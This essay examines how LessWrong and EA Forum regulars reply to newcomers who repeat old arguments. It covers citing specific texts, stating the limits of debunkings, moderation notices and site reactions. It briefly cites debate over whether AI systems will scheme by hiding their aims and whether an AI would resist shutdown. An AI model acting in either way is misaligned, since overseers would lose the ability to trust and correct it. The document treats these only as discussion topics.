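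### Naming the argument and the text

In the 2012 thread about a stricter LessWrong, the commenter who objected to telling people to read everything suggested that regulars could instead write "your arguments have already been discussed in depth in the following sequence: $url", where $url is the sequence's address. The commenter was debating a member who agreed that nobody should have to read all the Sequences but wanted everyone to have read two of them, on evidence and common errors in reasoning, which come up in nearly every discussion. The commenter thought those two were very useful but still preferred giving links in context over shutting out people who hadn't read them.

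Another participant proposed a narrower wording: "This is covered in [link to post], which is part of [link to sequence]." The newcomer gets one essay to read, with the rest of the sequence as background. The participant suggested practising on the threads about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, where newcomers' reasoning was often wrong but not hopeless.

In 2023, a commenter under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* asked the moderators to distinguish repeating an old argument from challenging one of the site's basic assumptions, which the commenter thought people should be free to do. The commenter's examples of old arguments were that a computer can't do any harm because people can unplug it, and that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. The commenter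 wrote that regulars had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on these arguments, so they could fairly link to the answer and invite the newcomer back when "confident you're not making the same arguments as the last dozen new users".

The moderator who drafted the FAQ on rejections replied that in the draft they had already asked people only to acknowledge existing work. A participant answered that someone with a good new argument didn't need to acknowledge anything. The participant preferred the wording "You made an argument that has already been addressed extensively on LessWrong" to a complaint that people had discussed a topic "without reading everything we've already written".

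The preferred wording is better because a newcomer can dispute it by showing how their argument differs from the old one. The complaint that a newcomer hasn't read enough applies to most people, since only about a quarter of respondents to the 2012 survey had read nearly all of even the Sequences. Without a link, though, the preferred wording still doesn't identify the earlier discussion.

The distinction is also hard to apply when somebody gives a new reason for an old conclusion. A newcomer who writes that advanced AI will be safe is challenging a basic assumption, but their argument may be old or new. A regular who recognises only the conclusion will assume every such post is a repeat.

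### Saying which arguments survive

Even a specific link may lead to a refutation of a weaker argument than the newcomer's. Another LessWrong commenter proposed that anyone who debunks a bad argument should explain the limits of the debunking, particularly when stronger arguments sound similar. The commenter added that they shouldn't imply that defeating some bad arguments for a view is strong evidence against the view.

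The commenter's main example was an essay by Yudkowsky in which a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme insists that past payouts are the only evidence that counts. The commenter thought that most of the essay was great, but that the part about AI associated a weak appeal to experience with everybody who doubts the risk. They listed three better arguments that the essay didn't answer, without endorsing all of them:

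- If people find current AI systems easy to steer, this is some evidence that they will be able to steer later ones. Nobody would dispute the reverse, since systems that were very hard to steer now would be a reason to worry more about the future.
- People who expect AI systems to scheme (to hide their real aims until they can act on them) should say what experiments could show this before it is too late.
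- Arguments that rely on concepts instead of experiments have a poor record, so an estimate of the chance of scheming should rest mostly on the simplest ones. The commenter half agreed, but pointed out that the same discount applies to arguments against scheming, and put the chance at about 25%.

Under the commenter's proposed test, people who reject a writer's conclusion for better reasons should be happy to endorse the writer's criticism of the bad ones. Passing this test is demanding, but the writer has to do it only once, while regulars may link to the result for years. However, a writer can't list arguments that nobody has thought of yet, so someone who links to a 2008 essay may have to add newer ones.

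A comment under *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* contains another reason for the norm. The commenter complained that discussion was usually "focused on dunking on bad arguments", and thought that defeating a bad argument against an idea should not make anyone more confident in the idea. In their view, MIRI became overconfident about how hard AI safety was because it kept answering weak critics instead of working out the best case for optimism. This is one person's reading of the history, but regulars could make the same mistake because they may hear dozens of weak objections for each strong one.

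### What newcomers should do

In its guide for new users, LessWrong asks people to show in their first post that they know the relevant earlier discussion and are building on it. Missing it isn't terrible, but the moderators may reject the post and point the newcomer to the material. Newcomers can question widely held positions, preferably by responding to the existing arguments and "showing why they're wrong". The original wording was "why you think they're wrong", but one reader wanted to cut "you think" to allow for a newcomer who had found a real mistake. The guide no longer includes those words.

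The FAQ draft included advice to criticise the reasons for a common view as well as the view itself. Suppose most members believe that an AI would resist shutdown because it needs to stay on to achieve its goal. A newcomer who criticises only the view might write that AI systems will let people switch them off, while one who criticises the reason might write that an AI whose whole goal is to translate one document gains nothing from staying on afterwards. The second version shows regulars that the writer knows the standard argument, and a stock link about shutdown would not adequately answer it.

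This also helps moderators. The moderator who drafted the FAQ asked how people could know their argument was new without knowing the standard ones, and why readers should assume it was. When dozens of people arrive each day asking "why not just X?", a moderator who sees a sentence about the usual answer can tell early on that the post may be worth their time.

According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, moderators also turn away posts that argue against a position without making clear who holds it. Making this clear can be difficult. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) set out to answer people who believed that their AI company, Mechanize, would help destroy the world, but complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They settled on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a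 canonical case. An EA Forum reader who found the general argument convincing, but the book's version fairly weak, wanted critics to use several texts and answer the best version.

Critics can reasonably try to answer the strongest version of an argument, but a newcomer won't know which version the regulars consider best. It would be fairer for the newcomer to choose one text and answer it, and for any regular who thinks another text is stronger to name it. Newcomers can also ask beforehand. An EA Forum member planning a critique asked for the best single article arguing that AI had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. They had considered a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but worried that it was unrepresentative because Carlsmith had originally put the risk at only 5% before 2070.

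The guide says that the people who least need its advice are the most likely to worry about it, while those who need it most will probably ignore it. LessWrong also shows a short version to people about to write their first post, and compares that post to a university application. One commenter said that, as a newcomer, they would have put off posting until they had an idea they were almost sure was good. When someone suggested that this might be the intention, a moderator said it wasn't, because the most scrupulous people, who might write the best posts, would delay for no good reason. The moderator added that the notice had not obviously reduced the number of people submitting posts in the week it had been up.

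The advice doesn't seem to have improved most comments either. During those weeks, moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard.

### Rewriting a dismissive reply

Suppose a newcomer writes that alignment will take care of itself, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would figure out what is right. A regular answers, "We've been over this a hundred times. Read the Sequences." The regular probably means the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In 2023, a moderator listed the thesis among the basics people should know before writing about AI.

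The regular could build a better reply one sentence at a time. The sentences in the right-hand column, read from top to bottom, make up the whole reply.

| What the sentence does | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Identifies the argument | "You're arguing that an AI clever enough to know what is right would also do it." |
| Names the text | "This essay argues against that, mostly in its second section." (with a link) |
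| Picks out the premise | "It accepts that the AI would know what is right, but not that knowing would make it care." |
| Admits what the text leaves out | "It doesn't cover the stronger argument that an AI trained on human writing will pick up human values." |
| Says what would reopen the question | "I'd look at this again if you could explain why knowing must lead to caring." |

The reply is 77 words long. If the regular has misunderstood the post, the newcomer can tell from the first sentence. The newcomer can respond to the third sentence without opening the essay, perhaps by arguing that anyone who really understands what is right is moved by it, which is a serious position in moral philosophy.

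The fourth sentence follows the norm about debunking, and people do make the stronger argument it mentions. In the discussion of that norm, someone pointed out that GPT-4 answers many moral questions correctly, even though material about human values is probably a small part of its training data, and concluded that human values are simpler and easier to learn than people had thought. A newcomer with this argument in mind would learn from the fourth sentence that the essay doesn't settle the matter.

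Some regulars will dislike the last sentence because it commits them to something and could restart a debate they are tired of. But it also limits the debate, because they can ignore answers that don't explain why knowing must lead to caring. A regular with time for only two sentences should probably keep the second and third, since the link is of little use if the newcomer can't tell which part of their argument it is supposed to refute.

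### Cases where citing fails

Sometimes there is no suitable explanation to cite. In 2023, a moderator wrote that newcomers often brought up quantum immortality, roughly the idea that people always survive in some branch of the universe and so never experience their own death. The moderator thought this was an unhelpful way to look at things, but knew of no short explanation that didn't depend on a lot of other philosophy.

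In other cases, a regular is relying on intuition. One participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's criticisms wanted him to set out the theory behind them, because correcting proposals one at a time meant repeating himself without advancing the debate. Another thought that his verdicts on particular proposals were valuable examples to learn from, and that trying to agree on general principles first had a very poor record. Whichever of them is right, a regular who rejects a proposal on intuition should say so. "I expect this to fail, but I can't point you to an argument" is more accurate than "we've been over this", and the newcomer then knows not to search for an earlier argument.

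In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky gave another reason why a standard text is hard to write. He said that readers have different ideas about why people might survive advanced AI, so each wants a different point addressed first, and some get loudly upset when he starts elsewhere. He had failed to find a good solution, so he published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

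Members have also proposed collecting the answers in one place. In 2012, one suggested putting the results of good discussions on the site's wiki. Another realised that the only reason they had never used the wiki was that it needed a separate account. In 2023, a member who had already tried to start a single agreed place for discussing the standard arguments proposed creating one.

A reply can also cite a text that doesn't answer the argument. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter replied that their insistence on empirical evidence was something Yudkowsky had "anticipated in the sequences", and linked to a LessWrong page on "logical rudeness". The reply would have passed the 2012 test because it named a text, but the commenter didn't explain which premise the page was supposed to refute. Even if demanding only one kind of evidence is bad manners in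 an argument, Barnett and colleagues could still be right that a theory makes too few testable predictions. A sentence like the third one in the table would have shown whether the commenter had an answer.

Some of the texts that regulars cite are disputed. One member of the 2012 thread complained that people reliably downvoted mistakes about the basic Sequences but let mistakes about ethics and AI pass, and wanted more members to read those parts so that they could downvote "failure". Another was happy to downvote people who misunderstood how beliefs relate to evidence, but thought it was wrong to downvote them for not sharing Yudkowsky's moral intuitions. Others doubted that readers agreed on what point the ethics essays made. A commenter reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had tried, without much success, to explain to Yudkowsky in the comments what was wrong with the quantum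 physics essays. A regular who links to disputed essays as the settled answer is misleading the newcomer, even if the link is precise.

In 2023, a moderator recommended that people who wanted to write about AI read *AGI Ruin* along with the researcher Paul Christiano's response to it, "so you understand what sort of difficulties the field is actually facing". Regulars could do the same whenever they know of a serious reply to the text they are citing. This adds a few words, and newcomers may find a better version of their own objection in the reply.

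If someone ignores a link, a regular who has named the text and the premise has done their share and can stop replying. But a newcomer who repeats their point may have read the text and found that it doesn't answer them, so the regular might first ask which part they disagree with. On LessWrong, a regular can also leave a discussion with "Bowing Out", a reaction (a small icon attached to a comment) that doesn't imply the objection has an answer. It replaced a reaction about whether the subject was worth getting into. The member who made the change compared it to leaving a dinner, where people say goodbye without announcing that they have better uses for their time.

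Any of these norms can fail if there are too many newcomers. A moderator defending the 2023 policy wrote that members have time to explain things when newcomers are few compared with existing members, but not when newcomers threaten to overwhelm them. If each of the nine comments that moderators rejected daily had received a reply like the one in the table, and each reply took five minutes, the replies would have taken 45 minutes a day. Staff were spending about 20 minutes a day on new and downvoted users. If six of the nine comments repeated common arguments, and adapting a saved reply to each took one minute, the total would have fallen to 21 minutes.

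This calculation was made before AI-written submissions became so numerous, and the staff can't reasonably spend five minutes answering a text that took its sender one minute to produce. If regulars have to ration careful replies, they should probably prioritize newcomers who have described the standard answer and said where it fails, since these newcomers are more likely than beginners to have a worthwhile point.

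### What the forums have adopted

LessWrong enforces the newcomers' side of these norms, since its moderators can reject a first post for ignoring earlier discussion. No forum seems to require regulars to cite that discussion when they reply that a point was already considered. Stack Overflow comes closest by requiring users who close a question as a duplicate to identify the earlier one.

LessWrong's rejection notice doesn't follow the 2023 proposal either. A writer learns that their post fails to build on earlier discussion "of its topic", though the participant who suggested a wording wanted to avoid complaints about topics. The new users' guide includes a promise that moderators will point rejected writers to relevant material, but the notice contains a link only if a moderator adds one.

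The closest thing to an "already considered" button is LessWrong's "Already addressed" reaction, which members can attach to comments. It means that someone has covered the point earlier in the same post or thread, not elsewhere on the site. While the staff were testing reactions, the label was "I already addressed this". In *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting*, one user suggested letting people select the passage where they had addressed the point, and another, who found the tone of some labels unpleasant, proposed "addressed elsewhere".

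The current label is less personal, but its description includes no way to point to a passage. Without one, "addressed elsewhere" would have let regulars claim with a single click that a point had been answered, without saying where. They might also have overused it. LessWrong once had a "locally invalid" reaction for marking a faulty step in an argument, and the member who managed the list removed it partly because people were using it on arguments they merely disagreed with.

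Other reactions could help newcomers. Someone who hears that their idea is old can attach "Why? / Citation?" to the reply to ask for a reason or source. "Misunderstands position?" marks a comment that seems to misunderstand what it argues against, and "Nice Scholarship!" praises finding and citing existing work. LessWrong doesn't seem to have published figures on whether anyone supplies a source when asked this way, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. The same member also removed a reaction that asked writers to elaborate, because it was among the least used and, as far as the member could remember, had never led anyone to do so. A user thought writers might respond more often if they were notified of the request as they are of an ordinary reply, instead of in a batch with karma changes.

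*Forum feature update* announced an EA Forum feature that prompts authors, before they publish, to consider showing their criticism to the people they are criticising. A similar prompt could ask for a link to the earlier discussion when a member types "we've discussed this before", but nobody seems to have tested one.
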